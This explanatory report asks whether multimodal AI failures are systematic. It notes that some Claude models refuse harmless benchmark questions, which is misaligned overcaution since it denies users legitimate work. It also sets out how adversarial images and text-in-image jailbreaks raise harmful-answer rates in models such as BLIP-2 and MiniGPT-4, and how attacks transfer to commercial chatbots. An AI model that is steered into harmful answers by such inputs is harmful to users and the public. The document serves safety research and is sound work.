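# Are the failures of multimodal AI models isolated or systematic?

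## How multimodal models work and the ways they fail

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. A user can ask it a question about a photograph and get an answer in words. Since 2023, researchers and users have published many cases in which these models misread simple pictures, misdescribe images that somebody has tampered with, or give harmful answers that their developers trained them not to give. It is often unclear whether a case affects one model or most of them.

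A typical account from June 2026, Zimmerman's *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (2026), describes work at Florida International University in which small changes to the pixels of images made AI models more likely to produce responses they would normally block. In one example, a doctored picture of a stoplight led a model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. Zimmerman names one model, BLIP-2, and writes that the images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses overall. The article places the risk mainly with open-source or lightly protected systems.

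*JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) tested only two models, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023 and both running on the same small language model, Vicuna-13B. Each model was asked 150 questions about transport. Altering the accompanying image raised the share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful from 30% to 75% for BLIP-2 and from 47% to 85% for MiniGPT-4. Since the rates were already high with unaltered images, there was not much of a safeguard to bypass. In the paper's printed example, about rolling through stop signs, BLIP-2 repeats the request instead of refusing it when shown the unaltered image. When shown the altered image, it gives a list of steps, one of which is to come to a complete stop.

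The experiment shows that someone with full access to either model can sharply raise its rate of harmful answers by changing only the image. Mia and Amini built a separate image for each model and did not try it on any other, so the experiment does not establish whether the same image would work across models. They also tested no commercial model and no system with a filter around it.

### How an image becomes input to a language model

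A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that the system has converted into lists of numbers. An image has to arrive in the same form. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, describe the design that most multimodal models follow. A vision encoder, which is a separate network that developers have already trained on images, typically divides the picture into small square patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A connector, often only a layer or two, converts those lists into the format of the language model's own tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens and the text tokens together and writes its answer one token at a time. If *x* is the image and *t* the text, the answer is

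*y* = *L*(*C*(*E*(*x*)), *t*)

where *E* is the encoder, *C* the connector and *L* the language model.

In this design the language model never receives the pixels, so it can only guess at any detail the encoder does not preserve. The connector may condense the image further. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the connector in Alibaba's model merges each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token.

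A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B and Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, pass patches of pixels to the language model with very little processing. They may differ less from models with an encoder than this suggests. Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of Gemma's 48 layers process an image in almost the same way whatever text comes with it, much as a separate encoder would.

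Developers reuse these parts heavily. *Scope* (2025) reports that the most popular encoders are of the same type as CLIP and SigLIP, two networks that learned to match images with their captions. Alibaba started Qwen3-VL's encoder from published SigLIP-2 files and trained it further. Google's Gemma 3 also has a SigLIP-style encoder, according to *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). InternVL3.5, from another developer, has its own encoder but uses Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. The parts are interchangeable enough that *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) could pair 70 encoders with three language models and train 210 multimodal models by one recipe. Two models with different names and owners may therefore share a large component, which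 is one possible explanation for failures they have in common.

### Where the safeguards are

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests largely through text, and a multimodal model inherits that training from the language model inside it. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this training extends to images in ten open models. When the written request was openly harmful, five of the ten refused more than 90% of the time, whatever picture came with it. The models were also given a neutral request for the steps of the activity in the picture, so that any harm had to come from the image. Refusal rates then ranged from 10% to 93% across models when the image showed a harmful scene, and from 62% to 100% when it contained harmful text instead. Refusal seems to depend on words, including words that the model reads in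 the image. Li and colleagues also traced refusal to an average of about 88 internal units per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Removing these units cut refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 percentage points.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request also depends on the form of the answer requested. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, prepared 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair asked for a written answer, and the other asked the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image. Averaged over five models, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marking requests than for written ones, depending on the subject. Adding safety instructions to the prompt did not close the gap.

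Many deployed systems also have a filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes filters that check whether an incoming image is of the kind the application expects, and detectors that look for instructions hidden in it. A filter often produces a hard refusal (an empty or blocked response) where the model itself would have written something. An adversarial image that works against the model alone can therefore fail against the product that contains it. But an attacker who adapts to a detector can often get past it.

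### Perception errors, adversarial images and jailbreaks

A perception error is a wrong answer about what an ordinary image shows, when nobody has altered the image to mislead the model. For example, one question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several developers get it wrong. The main difficulty for researchers is making sure that each question has one right answer and that people can see it in the picture. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026), which includes questions such as how many eggs three trays can hold, kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly.

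An adversarial image is one whose pixels somebody has deliberately adjusted to change a model's output. In the textbook case, a model labels an adjusted photograph of a panda as a gibbon, although a person still sees a panda. In the usual definition, the attacker adds a change δ to the image *x* and keeps its size within a limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that the model gives a different answer for *x* + δ than for *x*. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A larger ε gives the attacker more possible changes to choose from but makes the change easier to see. Such changes are not always invisible, although writers often describe them that way. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, Mia and Amini's altered image for BLIP-2 scored 0.47 against the original.

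A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give a harmful answer that its safety training should prevent. The advice about stop signs is a mild example. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge (a person or another model) counts as producing a harmful answer.

The categories overlap. The Florida researchers, for example, used adversarial images as jailbreaks. But a jailbreak can also be plain text or an ordinary photograph, and an adversarial image may only cause a wrong caption. A finding about one kind of failure should not be treated as evidence about another, since a model that miscounts mugs may still reliably refuse harmful requests.

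### What the attacker has, and what the attacker changes

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's files and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In practice, the developer must have released the model or agreed to cooperate. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, like any customer of a commercial service. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has one component, such as a public vision encoder, but not the rest. White-box results give an idea of the worst case. To attack a closed model with altered pixels, researchers often build the image using an open model and then test whether the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed one.

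Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 gray-box, and the other 9 combine these types. Much of the literature therefore covers attacks on models that the attacker does not control, although the Florida experiment was laboratory work on a model that the attacker did control.

An attacker can make fine changes to an image's pixels or add readable text to it. The pixel changes mean nothing to a person. They depend on how a particular network converts pixels into numbers, so their effect on a different network is uncertain. People can read the added text, and adding it requires no knowledge of the model's internals, but it has an effect only if the model can read it and treats it as an instruction. Smoothing or compressing an image can weaken fine pixel changes but does little about legible text. Better reading ability, though otherwise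 an improvement, makes a model more exposed to text attacks.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers demonstrated most of these attacks within about a year. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues built an adversarial image that jailbroke three small open models, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They had tuned the image on a few kinds of harmful content and, according to Communications of the ACM, were surprised that it weakened the models' safeguards much more widely. The same year Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested commercial chatbots with adversarial images built using open encoders. According to figures collected by Jain and colleagues, the images caused wrong descriptions in 22% of attempts on Google's Bard, 26% on Bing, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on Baidu's ERNIE. An attack that puts readable text in images, also first circulated in 2023, succeeded 82.5% of the time on average. In 2024 Xiangming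 Gu and colleagues showed in simulation that one adversarial image could spread through a large population of AI agents that pass images to each other.

### Why a pile of reports does not settle the question

People publish the failures that they went looking for. This is clearest in tests of perception, because their makers document how they chose the questions. Kelly and colleagues took their categories from widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered well. Both had good reason, since a test that every model passes does not measure their limits. But questions selected this way cannot show how often models fail in ordinary use.

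The effect on the scores can be large. Both tests appeared in November 2026 and consist of questions that people find easy. On the first, the five best models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On the second, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solves 65.6%, even though Su and colleagues count a question as solved if any of three tries is right, and no model gets above 27.5% on counting. The questions differ, and about two-fifths of those in *Humanity's First Exam* involve no image. Selection probably also accounts for part of the gap, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models available in mid-2026 had answered wrongly, and most of the models they scored came out later.

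Reports of attacks have the same problem in a less visible form, because an attack that fails seldom becomes a paper. Roughly half the entries in the table by Jain and colleagues give only a maximum success rate ("up to" some figure), which leaves out how the attack did on other models or under other conditions. Low results are rare, though one entry reports at most 15.8%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) criticises this "headline-driven" style and asks researchers to report every version of an attack they tried. Reporting only one version can also understate how vulnerable a model is. Across two families of attack and three models, the best single version's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests that at least one version broke.

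Studies still often use MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, as they did in 2023, because small open models are cheap to run and allow white-box access. Commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini appear less regularly. Ten papers on attacks against MiniGPT-4 provide a lot of evidence about that model but don't establish that other models share its weaknesses. To learn whether a weakness is general, researchers have to give the same inputs to many models and report both those that failed and those that did not.

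Most of the evidence also concerns still images. Of the 65 works in the survey, 58 involve images or video, but only 4 target video, and 9 involve audio. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign of uneven research rather than lower risk. In one of the few audio studies, spoken harmful requests succeeded about 70% of the time. In another, changes of language and accent raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points.

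## Five meanings of "systematic" and how to test each against chance

People who call a failure systematic may mean any of five things: one model fails repeatedly on an input, other models fail on the same input, one crafted input works on several models, one kind of attack works on every model, or the failures have a common cause. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others. Each claim needs its own comparison with chance, because even unrelated models sometimes fail on the same input.

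### The five meanings

A failure repeats within one model if the model fails on an input, or on close variants of it, more often than its general error rate predicts. Most models generate text partly at random, so a single wrong answer may be an accident. A model that errs on 10% of runs, whatever the picture, would get a given picture wrong four times out of four only once in 10,000 cases. If a model fails all four runs on one picture in a small test, the failure probably has to do with that picture. It may still be limited to that model, which could misread a particular clock every time while every competitor reads it correctly.

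Models count as failing on the same inputs if they get the same questions wrong more often than their separate error rates predict. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. Even when two models fail together more often than that, an attack on one may not work on the other. For example, both may miscount the overlapping mugs in the same photo, but an image with pixels adjusted to cause an error in one may not affect the other.

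Transfer means that an input crafted on one model also succeeds against another. The baseline is the second model's rate of wrong or harmful answers without the crafted change, which can be far from zero. If an image crafted on another model raised BLIP-2's rate of harmful answers from 30% with unaltered images to 32%, that would be very weak evidence of transfer. A random change of the same size is a stricter control, since any damage to a picture can cause errors. Transfer can also be limited to models that share a component. An image built on a public encoder might work on five models that contain the encoder, while even an image built specially for a sixth model fails.

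To find out whether one kind of attack works on all models, researchers build a new input for each model by the same general method, as Mia and Amini did for the two they tested. The baseline is how often each model gives harmful answers without the attack, over the same number of attempts. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts without the attack, 100 attempts will produce at least one such answer 63% of the time. Even if an attack works on every model, the reasons may differ. Harmful text inside an image might work on one product because the model follows written instructions wherever they appear, and on another because its filter checks only typed text.

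Failures have a common cause if the same feature of the models or their training produces them. Candidates include a shared encoder, similar training images and similar safety training. If a shared encoder played no part, pairs of models with the same encoder would fail on the same inputs no more often than equally accurate pairs with different encoders. Even if they do so more often, the encoder may not be the cause, because models with the same encoder often have other things in common. Changing the encoder and seeing whether the failures go away is more informative. A common cause can also produce failures on different inputs. If two models share an encoder that loses fine detail, both have to guess at it, and they may guess wrong on different images.

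### The co-failure rate of two models

Suppose two models answer the same questions and have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on a share *p*₁*p*₂ of the questions. For the general case, let *E*₁ equal 1 when the first model is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is the share of questions that both get wrong minus *p*₁*p*₂. Each variable has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)). The error correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

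*P*(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ·√(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this identity to study pairs of models that check the same statements. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess, or the shortfall if ρ is negative.

The error rates also put limits on the overlap, whatever the correlation. Two models cannot fail together more often than the better one fails at all. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable. These are the Fréchet limits:

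max(0, *p*₁+*p*₂−1) ≤ *P*(both wrong) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the square root in the formula is 0.09. With ρ = 0.5, the co-failure rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 55 questions. The table also gives the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of questions both models get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong.

| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Jaccard overlap |
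|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 190 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 145 | 0.38 |
| 1 (maximum) | 100 | 100 | 1 |

ρ cannot reach 1 when two models have different error rates. If one model errs on 10% of questions and the other on 5%, both would be expected to fail on 5 questions in 1,000 if their errors were independent, and they can both fail on at most 50. Even at that maximum, ρ is only 0.69. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also report each correlation as a share of the highest value that the error rates allow.

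A low correlation does not guarantee few joint failures. Two independent models that each err on 30% of questions are both wrong on 90 out of 1,000, more than the 55 for the correlated pair above. The number of joint failures is what mainly matters when using one model to check another, while the correlation is more useful for judging whether the models share a weakness. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

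### Correcting agreement for accuracy

How often two models are right or wrong together mostly reflects their accuracy, because accurate models are usually both right. In the example, two independent models are both right on 810 questions and both wrong on 10, so they agree 82% of the time. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, makes the same point.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*_obs is the observed agreement and *p*_exp the agreement expected from independent models with the same error rates, then

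κ = (*p*_obs − *p*_exp) / (1 − *p*_exp)

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed this measure for comparing the errors of image-recognition networks and people, picture by picture. For the pair with 55 joint failures, the models agree on 910 questions, and κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Kappa equals ρ whenever the two error rates are equal. In that case, a kappa of 0.5 is what one would see if the second model copied the first on half the questions, errors included, and answered the rest independently (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, 2025).

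Kappa is harder to interpret when the models differ in accuracy. If one model errs on 10% of questions and the other on 5%, kappa cannot exceed 0.64. It is zero if only one model makes errors and undefined if neither does. A low kappa between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect only their difference in accuracy. The Jaccard overlap expected by chance, meanwhile, rises with the error rate. For independent models, it is 0.05 when both err on 10% of questions and 0.33 when both err on half. An overlap of 0.33 would be strong evidence of a connection in the first case but no evidence in the second.

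All of these measures are also noisy, especially on small tests. Two unrelated models with 100 errors each in 1,000 questions will usually share between 5 and 15 of them, so 55 is far more than chance would produce. If they instead make ten errors each in 100 questions, the expected number of shared errors is one, but they will share three or more about 6% of the time, and three is enough to give a correlation of 0.22. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for kappa was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend bootstrapping, which is repeatedly drawing questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculating kappa each time to see how much it varies.

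Simulation can also supply the chance baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people and models on questions about images. For each model, it simulated 100 responders with the same accuracy as the model but with errors placed at random. It then compared the model's disagreement with people to the simulated responders' disagreement with people.

With three or more models, pairwise correlations between errors do not, in general, determine how often all the models fail on the same question, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Suppose each of three models errs on 100 of 1,000 questions and every pair shares exactly 10 errors, as independence predicts. All three could still fail together on anywhere from 0 to 10 questions, while full independence would give 1. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen compared failed together on 5.2%, about two and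 a half times the rate that a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations gave. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

### Uneven difficulty

A positive correlation can arise with no shared mechanism inside the models, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose all the errors fall on half of the 1,000 questions and each model independently gets 20% of that half wrong. Each model still errs on 10% of the whole test. But the joint failures now come to 500 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 20, twice as many as before, and ρ rises from 0 to 0.11. If the errors fall on only 200 questions, at a rate of 50%, there are 50 joint failures and ρ is 0.44. In general, if both models have the same probability *d* of failing on a given question and *d* varies from question to question,

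*P*(both wrong) = *p*² + Var(*d*)

where *p* is the average of *d*. Any variation in difficulty adds to the overlap.

Decades ago, software engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had given a theoretical reason to expect this. Programmers with similar training tend to misread the ambiguous parts of a shared specification in the same way.

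When models fail on the same inputs, the reason may be that those inputs are harder, rather than that the models share a component or a flaw. But difficulty can also depend on who or what is answering. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 types of question and found that the types people did best on tended to be the ones models did worst on (a rank correlation of −0.64). Counting objects and reading text in images, for example, were easy for people but among the tasks on which models were least accurate. If a picture is hard only for models, its difficulty still needs to be explained.

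Researchers can include difficulty in the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which

*P*(model *j* is right on question *i*) = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Under this baseline, models answer independently once these quantities are fixed. Jo and colleagues applied it to two large sets of multiple-choice results, one from 72 language models and the other from 451. Earlier baselines that accounted for accuracy but not difficulty had shown strong excess correlation in both sets. When the baseline included difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

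That result does not prove the models independent, because the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. If every model in a sample has the same flaw, the questions that expose it will look hard, and correcting for difficulty will hide the flaw. Jo and colleagues found signs of this. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have little excess correlation. Correlation among them appeared as models from other developers were added, because some of the added models correctly answered questions the OpenAI models had missed. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

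They advise deciding on theoretical grounds what the baseline should be allowed to explain, including a varied set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under several reasonable baselines. For the larger set, they concluded that some of the shared behaviour was real. The models clustered by developer and lineage, and differences in subject knowledge did not explain the clusters.

### Giving the same wrong answer

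Two models can both miscount a row of mugs for unrelated reasons. If they give the same wrong number, their errors are more likely to be related, because there are usually several wrong answers to choose from. On a question with four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared pairs of models from a set of 71 and found that when both were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

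Random choice sets the level of agreement expected by chance too low, however, because models pick some wrong options more often than others. If 70% of wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two unrelated models will agree on 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or about 54%, of the questions that both get wrong. The same problem affects counting questions. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, 173 of 303 counting errors were near misses, such as an answer that was off by one. If two unrelated models are each off by one, and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, they will give the same wrong number half the time.

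Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, deal with this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer is from the other models in their sample. They also split the rate of shared wrong answers into two factors:

shared wrong answers = *J* × *E*

*J* is the Jaccard overlap, and *E* is the share of joint failures in which the two models give the same answer. If the pair with ρ = 0.5 gave the same wrong answer in 60% of its joint failures, *J* × *E* would be 0.38 × 0.60, or about 0.23. For independent models choosing at random among three wrong options, the product would be less than 0.02. Reporting *J* and *E* separately shows whether models mainly fail on the same questions or mainly give the same wrong answers.

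When nearly every model gives the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models missed 160 of about 12,000 test questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option marked wrong, and in six of those seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. The official answer was usually sound on the other questions that every model missed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using numerical estimation questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The shared error could also come from properties of the questions or from knowledge absorbed from similar text, but the correlation alone could not distinguish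 between these two sources.

Images add a further risk because a picture may be ambiguous even when the question about it is clear. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions and discarded 115 for ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers and similar faults. All 251 had already passed a check in which at least three of four people answered the original question correctly.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

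Selecting questions that models have failed raises the measured error rate and distorts the correlation, sometimes severely. In the earlier example, two independent models made 100 errors each, 10 of them on the same questions. If the makers of a test keep only the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong, 190 remain. Each model now has an error rate of 53%, and independence would predict about 53 joint failures, but there are still only 10. The correlation is −0.9. The two unrelated models appear to have almost opposite weaknesses only because the makers removed every question that both got right.

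The Jaccard overlap stays at 0.05 because it ignores questions that both models get right. But its chance value at the new error rate is 0.36, so it too would wrongly suggest that the models avoid each other's mistakes.

Keeping only questions that one model failed can also raise the error rates of other models if their errors correlate with that model's. If the test makers keep 100 such questions, an unrelated model with a 10% error rate will still fail about 10 of them. A model with the same error rate whose errors correlate with the first model's at 0.5 will fail about 55. The two have the same error rate on the full test, but the selection makes the correlated model look more than five times worse.

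Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) observed this in practice in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn, removing the questions that were easy for that model. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, not far from guessing. Models built from the same base as the filtering model lost the most, and the ranking of the others changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators also disagreed disproportionately often on the questions that remained.

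Testing models released after the questions were chosen reduces this problem, but does not remove it if the new models descend from the old ones. Filtering the questions with several models from different developers also helps, because the questions then depend less on the quirks of one model.

Picking out the worst case after seeing the results has a similar effect. Kelly and colleagues wrote each question in four versions and tested whether models tend to fail on the same one. For questions on which at least three models failed, the worst version accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. Chance alone would put this share above an even 25%, because the worst version is picked after the failures are counted. Assigning each model's failures to a random version gave a share of 43%. The 18-point gap between 61% and 43% is the evidence that models tend to fail on the same version.

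### What zero failures can establish

A test in which nothing goes wrong does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1−*p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which the probability equals 0.05. Solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≤ 3/*n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to safety tests, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 requests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 requests, the limit is 0.14%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a test using a widely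 used set of 313 requests would produce no harmful answers about 73% of the time. In a product that handles millions of requests, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean thousands of harmful answers.

The same caution applies to shared failures. If two unrelated models each make ten errors on a test of 100 questions, they will have no failures in common about a third of the time. A moderately correlated pair could also have none by luck, so this result is weak evidence that the models fail independently.

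The bound assumes that trials are independent, which related inputs are not. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns against counting invoices that follow one supplier's template as separate trials, because a system that reads one correctly will probably read them all. Similarly, 3,000 slight variations of one street scene provide much less evidence than 3,000 different scenes. The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. An attacker looks for images that work rather than drawing them at random, so a model that passes 3,000 ordinary requests may still fail on the first image built to mislead it.

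## Whether a failure repeats in the same model

The direct way to tell a repeatable failure from an accident is to give a model the same input several times and compare the answers, which often differ. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can vary even with the randomness setting at zero because the steps differ each time.

A model can repeat most of its errors even when its accuracy varies between runs. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged from home videos whether a child showed signs of autism. Over five runs of an identical request, its accuracy averaged 73%, and the best and worst runs differed by 7 percentage points. But with the simplest version of the request, the model wrongly flagged the same nine of 43 clips in every run. A typical run had about 12 or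 13 errors, so most were repeats.

### Questions in families of four

*Humanity's First Exam* tests the same thing on a much larger scale. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 questions, six times each, and collected 58,752 answers. The models could not search the web or run code. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill and logic.

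A variant can have a different picture and a different answer from the original question. In one family, every question is about the colours of certain letters in a picture. One question is about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another is about the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Kelly and colleagues selected the variants in the same way as the originals, keeping only those that at least one model in a panel had failed.

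Four people answered each original question without a calculator or other aids. On the questions in the final test, they were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. The five best models score higher than one person working alone, at 96% to 98% on a single try. How people compare on consistency is less clear, because each person answered only once and nobody answered the variants. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that three of the four solved.

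### Measuring success and consistency

Suppose a model answers a question *n* times and gets it right *c* times. Two scores describe what would happen in *k* tries:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them are. With a single try, the two are the same.

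A model that is right in five of six runs has a pass@1 of 5/6, or 83%. All 15 ways to pick four of the six runs include a right answer, so its pass@4 is 100%. Only five of them leave out the failed run, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. That is lower than the 48% chance that a model with a true success rate of 5/6 gets four runs in a row right. The formula is still correct on average, because such a model sometimes gets all six runs right and then scores 100%.

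The family scores combine the four questions *j* in a family:

family pass@*k* = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@*k*ⱼ)

family pass^*k* = ∏ⱼ pass^*k*ⱼ

Family pass^4 is strict because it requires 16 right answers out of 16. A model that always answers three of a family's four questions correctly and gets the fourth right in five of six runs scores 33%. If it gets each of the four right in five of six runs, it scores 1.2%.

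Family pass@4 is very lenient, because one right answer among the 16 is enough, whichever question it belongs to. A model can fail one of the four questions on every attempt and still score 100%. Nearly all the models score between 99% and 100%, but that doesn't mean they can answer every question in the test.

Pass@*k* alone also cannot show whether failures repeat. In the test by Su and colleagues, the best model had a pass@3 of 65.6%, so it failed all three tries on the other 34.4% of the questions. It may never be able to answer many of these. But a model with a 30% chance of success on each try at every question would get about the same score.

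### How often the models fail, and fail again

The five best models in the test by Kelly and colleagues average 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on a single try (pass@1) become large on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

This is partly because even rare errors add up over 16 answers. But the models get all 16 right more often than their single-try accuracy would suggest. GPT-6 Astra is right 96.8% of the time. If its errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right in 59% of families, but it does so in 83.4%. Its errors recur on a small number of questions.

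The last column of the table shows, for seven of the models, the chance that after one failure, the next three tries at the same question also fail. This equals the rate of four failures in a row (100% minus pass@4) divided by the rate of single failures (100% minus pass@1).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | After one failure, next three also fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 95% |
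| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 52% |

For 17 of the 18 models, the chance that a failure repeats is between 52% and 71%. If failures had nothing to do with the question, it would be about 3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which fails most often, and much lower for the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra makes the fewest errors, but its errors are the most likely to repeat. Nearly all of them come from about 11 questions that it almost never gets right.

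About 95% of the failures are wrong answers, 3% are hard refusals, and 2% are answers cut off by the length limit. The refusals all come from Anthropic's models and are concentrated in a few families, although the questions are harmless. Without the refusals, Claude Opus 5.5 would score 67.4% on family pass^4 instead of 63.0%. A filter can therefore also cause repeatable failures, even on questions the model could have answered.

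### Images and extra reasoning

The models are least consistent on questions with images. The nine best models score between 83% and 97% on family pass^4 for text-only families, and between 64% and 89% for families with images. The difference between text-only and image scores is 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra but about 45 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Fable 5.1.

Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, sort the wrong answers by cause. It classed 73% as errors of visual perception. The most common were mistakes about a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). The judge was one of the models under test, and people only spot-checked its labels. But a second judge from another developer, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of perception errors at 72%. Since 58% of the questions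 include an image, perception accounts for somewhat more than its share of the errors.

More reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for questions with strict rules about the answer and 1.9 points for counting objects.

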